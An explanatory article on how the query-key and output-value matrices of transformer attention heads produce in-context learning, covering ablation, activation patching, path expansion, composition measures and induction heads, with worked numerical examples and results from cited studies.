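# How attention parameters shape in-context learning in transformers

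## Attention parameters, the residual stream and in-context learning

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, until its predictions fit a large body of text. The parameters then stay fixed, but the model can still learn to do an unfamiliar task correctly from a few examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning. Attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another, explain much of this ability. Each head has four trained matrices.

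The subject divides into three questions about those matrices. What do they compute when the model processes a prompt? How does training give them values that let the model learn from a prompt? Since a single head can have two million parameters, which directions of change in those parameters affect the output at all?

### From tokens to logits

An embedding matrix gives each token in the prompt a vector of d numbers, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. A layer has two kinds of component, several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both work by addition. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI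 from the Inside*, write it out, the stream at any depth is a running sum:

stream at position i after layer L = embedding of token i + everything the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to L have written at position i

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities. The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

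Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, the logit of the correct token is also a sum with one term per component, apart from a rescaling. The rescaling comes from layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a factor proportional to its norm, and most equations leave it out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's term its direct effect.

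Whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later component writes its negative, so a head in layer 20 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote. An MLP acts on each position separately, computing W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the model learns from earlier in the prompt has to pass through at least one head.

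### One attention head

Write x_i for the residual stream at position i as the head receives it. The head first makes three shorter vectors at every position, a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

Each has d_h numbers, often 64 or 128. The head then scores every earlier position j, and position i itself, by how well the key at j fits the query at i:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h

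A softmax over positions turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

Finally the head averages the values by those shares, and the fourth matrix maps the result back to d numbers:

o_i = W_O (a_i1 v_1 + … + a_ii v_i)

The model adds o_i to the stream at position i, along with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results and multiplying by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the result is the same as running the heads independently and adding their outputs.

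If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their shares of a head's attention are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head mostly copies from the first position. If all three scores were 0, each position would get a third. The shares always sum to one, so a head always attends to at least one position. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found heads that put their attention on the first token of the prompt when there was nothing to retrieve.

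W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head attends to (the QK circuit), and W_V and W_O determine what it writes to the residual stream from those positions (the OV circuit). Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but the steps are otherwise the same. Qwen3-4B, for instance, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value groups per layer.

W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the attention parameters. The shares a_ij are the attention pattern, which is easy to confuse with the parameters because many papers call both "weights". Pythia 6.9B, an open model that researchers often use, has about 2.1 million attention parameters in each head, and they are the same for every prompt. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head also computes 500,500 shares, all of which depend on the prompt's text.

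This is how a model with frozen parameters can adapt. Changing one word in the prompt changes the key and value at that position. It may also change the share of attention that each later position gives to that word, and then everything that later layers read from those positions. Training fixes how the model looks things up, but what it can find depends on the prompt. The idea is older than transformers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to work on "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and to a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to perform regression on examples in its input.

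### In-context and in-weights learning

Gao and Gao show a language model a dozen lines, each a sentence followed by an arrow and an invented label. "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" gets the label "bar", and a sentence about a gorgeous evening with old friends gets "foo". The last line says the writer would not go back to some place, and stops at the arrow. The model answers "bar". Its training text could not have taught it that "bar" marks a complaint, so it must have worked out the pairing within a single pass over the prompt.

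By contrast, when a model is asked which country Paris is in, the prompt does not contain the answer, so the model relies on an association stored in its parameters during training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) call the slow acquisition of such associations in-weights learning, and they test it separately from in-context learning. Their transformer saw eight pairs of a handwritten character and a label, then a ninth character to label. To test in-context learning, they used two characters that the model had not seen in training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so the model could learn the labels only from the prompt and chance accuracy was one half. To test in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training and left the queried character out of the eight pairs,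 and chance accuracy was about 1 in 1,600.

Training on sequences that drew on many classes and repeated the same characters in clusters favoured in-context learning at the expense of in-weights learning. A single model did both well only when a few classes were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. In-context learning was also not always permanent. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a model that can solve a task either way tends to use the context first and gradually switch to memorised pairs. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions for that rise and fall from a simplified model in which a gate selects either an in-weight predictor or an in-context one.

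In-context learning also depends on trained parameters, so the term "in-weights" can mislead. The difference is whether the particular answer comes from the prompt or is stored in the parameters. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a theoretical study from 2026, shows this difference in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. It splits the learned matrices into 28 interpretable directions and finds that learning concentrates on four of them. Three together carry out in-context learning, and the fourth stores a memorised map from each token to its usual partner.

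### Two measures

Researchers measure in-context learning in two main ways, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) treated as distinct conceptions in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model gives the right output for a new input when the prompt also contains worked examples of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ten examples per prompt and averaged accuracy over 19 language tasks.

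The other needs no task. It takes ordinary text and asks how much better the model predicts late in a passage than early on. With L_t for the average loss on the t-th token,

token-loss difference = L_50 − L_500

A positive value means that the extra context helped. The name and sign follow Yin and Steinhardt; Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and call the result the in-context learning score. The choice of 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary, though Olsson and colleagues report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

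The measures can disagree badly. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the token-loss difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4, then hardly moved. A gain of 0.4 nats raises the probability of the right token by a factor of about 1.5. The difference was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good at picking up tasks from examples. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the subtraction cancels that advantage. For example, a model with losses of 4.0 and 3.6 at the two positions gets the same score as one with losses of 2.8 and 2.4.

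*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) argues that on ordinary text the difference mostly reflects exact copying, because many tokens repeat a sequence that appeared earlier. The paper's training scheme, which masks tokens that copying could predict, masks 31.7% of tokens. Few-shot tasks, by contrast, often require an output that appears nowhere in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures depend on different heads, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirmed this in newer models. A claim that a head "drives in-context learning" therefore means little unless it specifies which measure was used.

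### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. The experimenter replaces the component's output, runs the model again and measures how much worse it performs. Zero ablation is the simplest method, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which removes information specific to the prompt. Resample ablation uses the component's output from an unrelated prompt. The choice of replacement can change the result. For one last-layer head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been pushing that logit up. Removing the head's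 output reduced the norm of the residual stream, so layer normalisation scaled up everything that was left. A sensible experiment also ablates random heads for comparison, preferably from the same layers, as Gao and Gao do.

Backup is a harder problem. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed, a later one appears to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda measured this "self-repair" for single heads on general text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes later in the network have made up the other 0.3. The compensation was partial and very noisy from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation.

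Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They varied the strength λ of an upstream signal from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each downstream unit supported the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. The support followed a straight line, own + γλ, with a fixed slope γ for each unit. Of 81 units across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 the slope was negative. Those 52 were already opposing the signal when it was intact, so removing it increased their support for the verdict. The lines also predicted the support at intermediate doses left out of the fit, but the evidence comes mainly from one kind of task. On either account, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a head is unimportant. A large drop shows that the model relied on the head's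 output, but doesn't show what that output contained.

Activation patching is better suited than ablation to finding out what information an activation carries. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching means running the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its value from the Louvre prompt. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so patching preserves that information, whereas ablation would disturb it too.

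The direction of the patch also matters. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, and putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one brings it back, but corrupting one changes nothing, so both look dispensable. If the behaviour requires both heads, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring only one has no effect. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, and a result for one family of prompts may not hold for another. A late component can restore the right answer just by passing on what earlier components computed. Like ablation, patching changes activations and leaves W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O alone, so it can locate a head that matters without showing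 what in the head's matrices produces its behaviour.

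## Reading what a head does from its query-key and output-value matrices

In a small enough model, researchers can see what a head does by multiplying its matrices together, without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how to do this for transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLPs.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps. Substituting q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j into the attention score, and v_j = W_V x_j into the head's output, gives

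s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_h

o_i = a_i1 (W_O W_V) x_1 + … + a_ii (W_O W_V) x_i

where ᵀ marks a transpose. W_Q and W_K affect the model only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_O and W_V only through W_OV = W_O W_V. Two heads with different parameters but the same products behave identically. Each product has d × d entries, but its rank is at most d_h, because everything has to pass through a query, key or value of d_h numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an open model with d = 768 and d_h = 64, a head's values can carry at most 64 independent directions out of the stream's 768.

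To show that where a head attends is separable from what it moves, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice. They record every attention pattern in the first run and hold those patterns fixed in the second. With the patterns fixed, and ignoring layer normalisation, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens. The current token can therefore change how strongly a head attends to an earlier position, but not what information the head moves from it.

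### From matrices to tables of tokens

Write W_E for the embedding matrix, W_U for the unembedding matrix, and t_i for the token at position i, written as a one-hot vector. A "zero-layer" transformer embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits are W_U W_E t_i. The product W_U W_E is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Since these logits depend only on the current token, the best the model can do is learn how often each token follows any given token, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

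An attention layer adds the heads' outputs to the stream before the unembedding. Multiplying out the product gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

where the sums run over heads h and positions j, and each head has its own a_ij and W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits. The scores expand in the same way, into t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E t_j / √d_h. So each head has two tables:

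- W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the score of every possible earlier token for every possible current token.
- W_U W_OV W_E gives the change in every next-token logit when the head attends to a given earlier token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

Combining an entry from each table gives a skip-trigram, a pattern in which an earlier token and the current token raise the probability of a particular next token. One example from Elhage and colleagues involves how tokenizers split names. The name "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" when it opens a paragraph or a quotation. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The model then completes a name it has seen in the prompt, which is a primitive kind of in-context learning. Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models used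 much of their capacity for this kind of copying.

Splitting the skip-trigram between two tables forces a particular kind of error, because the first table relates the earlier token to the current one, the second relates the earlier token to the next one, and neither relates all three. Suppose a head gives half its attention to "keep" when the current token is either "in" or "at", and that attending to "keep" adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 1 to the logit of the last word in the correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The direct path W_U W_E could lower the logit of "bay" after "in", but it would do so whether or not "keep" had appeared. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables of trained models. The head probably still improves the model's predictions overall, since the correct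 phrases are common and little else in the model raises the logits of the wrong ones.

The tables also don't show how positions compete for attention. Suppose one earlier token has a score of 5 and the rest of the prompt carries the same total weight as one token with a score of 0. The first token gets 99% of the head's attention. If the prompt also contains a token with a score of 8, that share falls to about 5%. The new token may not affect the logits directly, but it almost eliminates the skip-trigram's effect. Two heads can use this competition to predict a token that should follow only when exactly one of two earlier conditions holds, which no sum of separate skip-trigrams can do. The tables therefore record the parameters completely, but predicting what a head will do also requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together.

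### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

The matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies, and based it on the eigenvalues of M. An eigenvector v of M satisfies Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens, such as all the plural nouns, or one word with and without a capital letter. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. A copying head should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Computing the eigenvalues takes little compute, because reordering the factors into W_V W_E W_U W_O gives a d_h × d_h matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues.

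By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

| | attend to token 1 | attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| change in logit of token 1 | 5 | 4 |
| change in logit of token 2 | −2 | −1 |

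This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet attending to token 2 lowers the logit of token 2. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues show that a head copies on average. Copying is less clearly defined in somewhat larger models, where Elhage and colleagues found heads that passed on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This helps with pronouns and verb endings but doesn't repeat any token.

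### Composition across layers

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer read a stream that already contains the first layer's output. Write e_j for the embedding of the token at position j and w_j for what the first-layer heads wrote there. A second-layer head's score, times √d_h, is then

(e_i + w_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + w_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + w_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK w_j + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j

The term e_iᵀ W_QK e_j compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The term w_iᵀ W_QK e_j is query composition, because the query uses w_i, which an earlier head wrote. The term e_iᵀ W_QK w_j is key composition, because the key uses an earlier head's output. Induction heads depend on key composition. The last term, w_iᵀ W_QK w_j, involves both. In value composition, the head moves W_OV w_j as well as W_OV e_j, so it passes on information that an earlier head had already moved.

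Since w_j consists of first-layer outputs, each of these terms contains a product of matrices from two different heads. For key composition, the product is the later head's W_QK times the earlier head's W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They describe how strongly a later component responds to an earlier component's output, even with many layers in between, though the model never stores them.

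Two heads linked by value composition act like an extra head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both attend to the previous token, the combination moves information from two tokens back. GPT-2 Small has 144 real heads and 9,504 such pairs, so these virtual heads could in principle do a great deal, but they did little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. Elhage and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed and ran the model repeatedly, first letting no head's output into the residual stream, then only outputs computed from the embeddings, then also outputs that had passed through one earlier head. The last step barely reduced the loss. This rules out a large role only for value composition, because fixing the patterns preserves any query and key composition that contributed to them.

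To find composing heads from the parameters alone, Elhage and colleagues defined a composition score. For key composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

with W_QK from the later head, W_OV from the earlier one, and ‖·‖ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of W_QK, and value composition uses the later head's W_OV in its place. The score is zero if the later head ignores everything the earlier head writes. Their first published diagram showed key composition with just one first-layer head, but it contained a mistake. Their software had reordered the matrices before taking the norm, which is legitimate for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram showed more composition, including two induction heads that also read from a head attending to the last several tokens.

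The score works less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) say one likely reason is that a few directions with large singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) dominate the norm. *Talking Heads* gets a clearer signal by splitting each matrix into its singular components and scoring them separately. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead ignore magnitudes and compare the d_h-dimensional space an earlier head writes to with the space a later head reads from, adding up the squared cosines of the angles between them. The result ranges from 0 for no overlap to d_h for identical spaces.

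In a two-layer model, this overlap was large only between the strongest induction head and each of two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for only one of these two pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the two measures broadly agreed over all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. The overlap measure's top pairs included more of the heads that earlier experiments had linked to a name-completion task, in which the model reads that Mary and John went out and that John gave something to someone, and must supply "Mary". However, the overlap measure counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as its main one. A high value on either measure also shows only that a later head can read what an earlier one writes, not that it does so on real text.

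### What the algebra leaves out

An MLP's nonlinearity stops path expansion, so no fixed table connects input tokens to attention scores beyond it. But the score is still x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_h in terms of the stream, so researchers can expand it in something other than tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the stream from a small number of active directions called features, and used W_QK to calculate how much each pair of query and key features added to a head's score.

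In one prompt, Kamath and colleagues asked the model in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). In the heads that turned "small" into "large", features for the idea of an opposite contributed on the query side and features for adjectives contributed on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model give synonyms of "petit" such as "faible", and suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. This is good evidence that the bilinear form remains useful in a production model. However, the bilinear form explains attention scores, not how the softmax divides attention among positions, and the researchers still had to look by hand for cases where a head attended to one position because it avoided another.

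Layer normalisation is a smaller obstacle. It subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector at each position, divides by the standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets before the head reads the result. Everything except the division folds into the neighbouring matrices. The division rescales each position by a different amount. At the query position i, this makes the whole attention pattern sharper or flatter. At a key position j, it raises or lowers that position's score relative to the others.

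Treating the normalisation scale as fixed can cause large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used this assumption to estimate each head's direct effect on the correct logit in GPT-2 Small, then compared the estimate with the effect of subtracting the head's output before the final normalisation. The estimates were off by 49% of the true effect on average. They then replaced the scales with constants, one block at a time, while fine-tuning the model, and the error vanished. Across GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the loss on filtered text by about 0.03 to 0.1. The algebra is exact for the new models, which are similar but not identical to the originals.

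Rotary position encoding changes the QK circuit itself. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on position, and as García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, write it out, the score becomes

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ R_(j−i) (W_K x_j) / √d_h

where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two positions. A head then has a different matrix W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K for every distance, and the plain product W_Qᵀ W_K is only the one for distance zero. The OV circuit is the same at every distance. García-Castellanos and colleagues tried rotating the values as well, which makes what a head moves depend on distance too. In a model with 354 million parameters, this raised a few-shot score from 0.166 to 0.186.

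Each pair of query-key and output-value products describes only one head, so it may not capture a computation spread over several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that some computations are spread this way.

### Shared keys and values

Grouped-query attention makes heads less independent because they share key and value matrices. In Qwen2.5-7B, each key-value head (one W_K and one W_V) serves seven query heads, each with its own W_Q and W_O. These seven heads can attend to different positions and write in different directions, but they all receive the same value vector from any one position.

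In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in one or two heads and so makes large models easier to study. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were completing names as described above, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew. The last three columns give the number of ablations needed.

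| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are consistently lower, but they aren't directly comparable with Pythia's because ablating a key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that shares it. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five "heads" that mattered most for names all belong to a single group, so they are one ablation listed five times. On repeated tokens, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Those six are about 5% of the 112 heads that can be removed separately in Qwen2.5-7B, while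 the 28 are about 3% of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. Qwen2.5-7B's share is also higher for names, at one in 112 against three in 1,024. Its share is lower only for facts, but there Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 was given questions to answer. When Pythia-6.9B was tested on all the facts it knew itself, four ablations were enough.

It is also doubtful that the single decisive heads are circuits for these tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the same key-value head in the first layer dominates both the name and fact tasks. All later layers build on that one, so removing the head may disrupt the model's processing of any text. Venkatesh's control ablations, in middle or other layers, don't test for that.

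Differences in data and training could account for much of what remains. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention. Within Qwen2.5, where every model uses grouped-query attention, the most important head for names is in layer 23 of the smallest model and layer 0 of the other two, so the type of attention alone doesn't determine where a circuit forms. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found the induction heads clustered in layer 12 of a model that derives keys and values from one compressed vector, and hypothesizes that this sharing put them there. Testing either idea would take pairs of models trained identically except for the sharing.

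## How an induction head copies from context

An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the prompt. If B followed A earlier and the current token is A, the head raises the logit of B. In a story about Mrs Dursley, it makes "Dursley" more likely each time "Mrs" recurs. A skip-trigram head needs a suitable table entry for each combination of tokens, but an induction head works for almost any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training. It does this through key composition with a head in an earlier layer.

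### The circuit on A B … A

Suppose a 20-token prompt has token A at position 7, token B at position 8 and A again at position 20, and the model has to predict the next token. The embeddings of the two tokens are e_A and e_B, and this example omits MLPs and layer normalisation.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 8, which holds B, the head reads e_A from position 7 and adds P e_A to the stream, where P is the head's W_OV. The stream at position 8 then contains e_B + P e_A, which encodes both B and the A before it.

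In a later layer, the induction head makes a query at position 20 from e_A and compares it with the key at every position. The score for position 8, times √d_h, includes the key-composition term

e_Aᵀ W_QK P e_A

The attention score is large if W_QK P matches each token to itself, meaning the table W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E has high values on its diagonal. Position 7 contains A but doesn't get a high score, because the trace in its key comes from the token at position 6.

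The induction head then moves W_OV (e_B + P e_A) from position 8 to position 20. Its OV circuit copies tokens, so W_U W_OV e_B raises the logit of B.

The size of the rise depends on how far the score for position 8 exceeds the others. Suppose the other 19 positions have the same score. With an advantage of 3, position 8 gets e³ / (e³ + 19) = 20.1 / 39.1, or about 0.51 of the attention. With an advantage of 6, it gets 403 / 422, or about 0.95. If full attention to B would add 5 to B's logit, the head adds about 2.6 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. This multiplies the odds of B against a token that isn't in the prompt by about 13 in the first case and 120 in the second. Longer prompts need a larger advantage because attention is split among more positions. Among 1,000 positions, an advantage of 6 gives the match only 0.29 of the attention, and reaching 0.95 takes an advantage of about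 9.9.

When the current token has not appeared before, there is nothing to copy. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads then attend to the first token of the prompt and have almost no effect on the output.

### The circuit in trained models

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model in two ways. They first applied their eigenvalue test to both halves of the circuit. If a head matches identical tokens, the eigenvalues of W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E should be mostly positive, and if it copies, so should those of W_U W_OV W_E. Both sets were strongly positive for all the induction heads. The researchers had selected these heads for their large key composition, which can have either sign, so the test wasn't circular. They then ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, but the heads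 still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repeat.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of the heads' behaviour this simple account explains. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis describes replacing the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact A B … A matches, and otherwise to the first token, prevented about 65% of the increase. Adding matches on two tokens (A B C … A B) prevented another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

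An induction circuit can also use query composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies its position into the current A's stream. If the previous A is at position 7, the induction head's query shifts this to position 8, and the head attends there. Models with rotary encoding can't do this because they never write positions into the stream.

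In rotary models, a head that matches tokens by content should work at any distance, so the rotation should have little influence on its scores. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) tests this with ρ, a number computed from each head's matrices that is low when the head is weakly coupled to the rotation. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower ρ were better at induction, with rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 7–30% of heads with the lowest ρ. Many other heads also had a low ρ, so it can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them by itself.

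### Why one layer is not enough

A head's score for position j depends only on the residual stream at j and at the current position. In the first layer, the stream at j contains the token at j and possibly its position, but nothing about the token before it. A first-layer head can therefore attend to the earlier A, but it can't attend to B on the basis that B came just after A.

A large number of heads could in principle get round this together. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that the model would have to be very large. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of numerical precision solves the task on all sequences of length n, even with an alphabet of only three symbols, then

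h × m × p ≥ c n

for some constant c > 0. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows only as the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits, f_1 to f_k, and Bob has an index i. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name f_i. Since she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least k bits. Now suppose that they share a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They form the sequence

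e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

where Bob sets e_i to "?" and every other e to 0. The last token is "?", and the token that followed the earlier "?" is f_i, so the transformer's final output is the bit Bob needs.

Bob can compute that output without seeing Alice's bits. Each head's output is a weighted average of values, so for each head Alice only has to send the average over her own positions and the logarithm of their total weight. That takes m × p bits per head and h × m × p bits in all, up to a constant factor. The total must be at least k = (n − 1)/2. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer mixes Alice's tokens with Bob's before the second layer computes its keys and values. An MLP after the attention layer doesn't help a one-layer model, since the proof allows any function from the final stream to the output.

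The bound describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with sequence length, and it doesn't rule out solving the task by brute force on short sequences. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, h × m × p is about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out these models solving the task, but they formed no induction heads in training.

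### The evidence from Olsson and colleagues

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens in the context, so their proposal does not address whether the same heads drive few-shot accuracy. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and called their evidence for large models preliminary and indirect.

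Because MLPs make the matrices hard to interpret, researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour. They repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how strongly each head attended to the tokens that had followed the current token in earlier repeats. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to those tokens and raises their logits.

The table gives their own ratings of six lines of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

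| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models with MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | not tested |
| The same heads also match abstract patterns | not rated | plausibility only |
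| The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | weak (strong for some contribution) | not rated (medium for some contribution) |
| Large models resemble small ones | not applicable | analogy |

Induction heads formed abruptly within the first few billion tokens of training in every model with more than one layer. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appeared in the same window. The model's predictions also changed as one would expect if it were copying from context. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, it got better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". But the shared timing could have a common cause. Models may first become able to compose heads at this point, which could allow other useful circuits to form along with induction heads. The evidence is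 also coarser for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each.

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a trained number, one per head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is near 0, the key at B's position is nearly the key of A, and the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change showed the jump in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models lack the jump because they lack this access to the previous token, but much weaker evidence about a 40-layer model, which has many other ways to combine heads.

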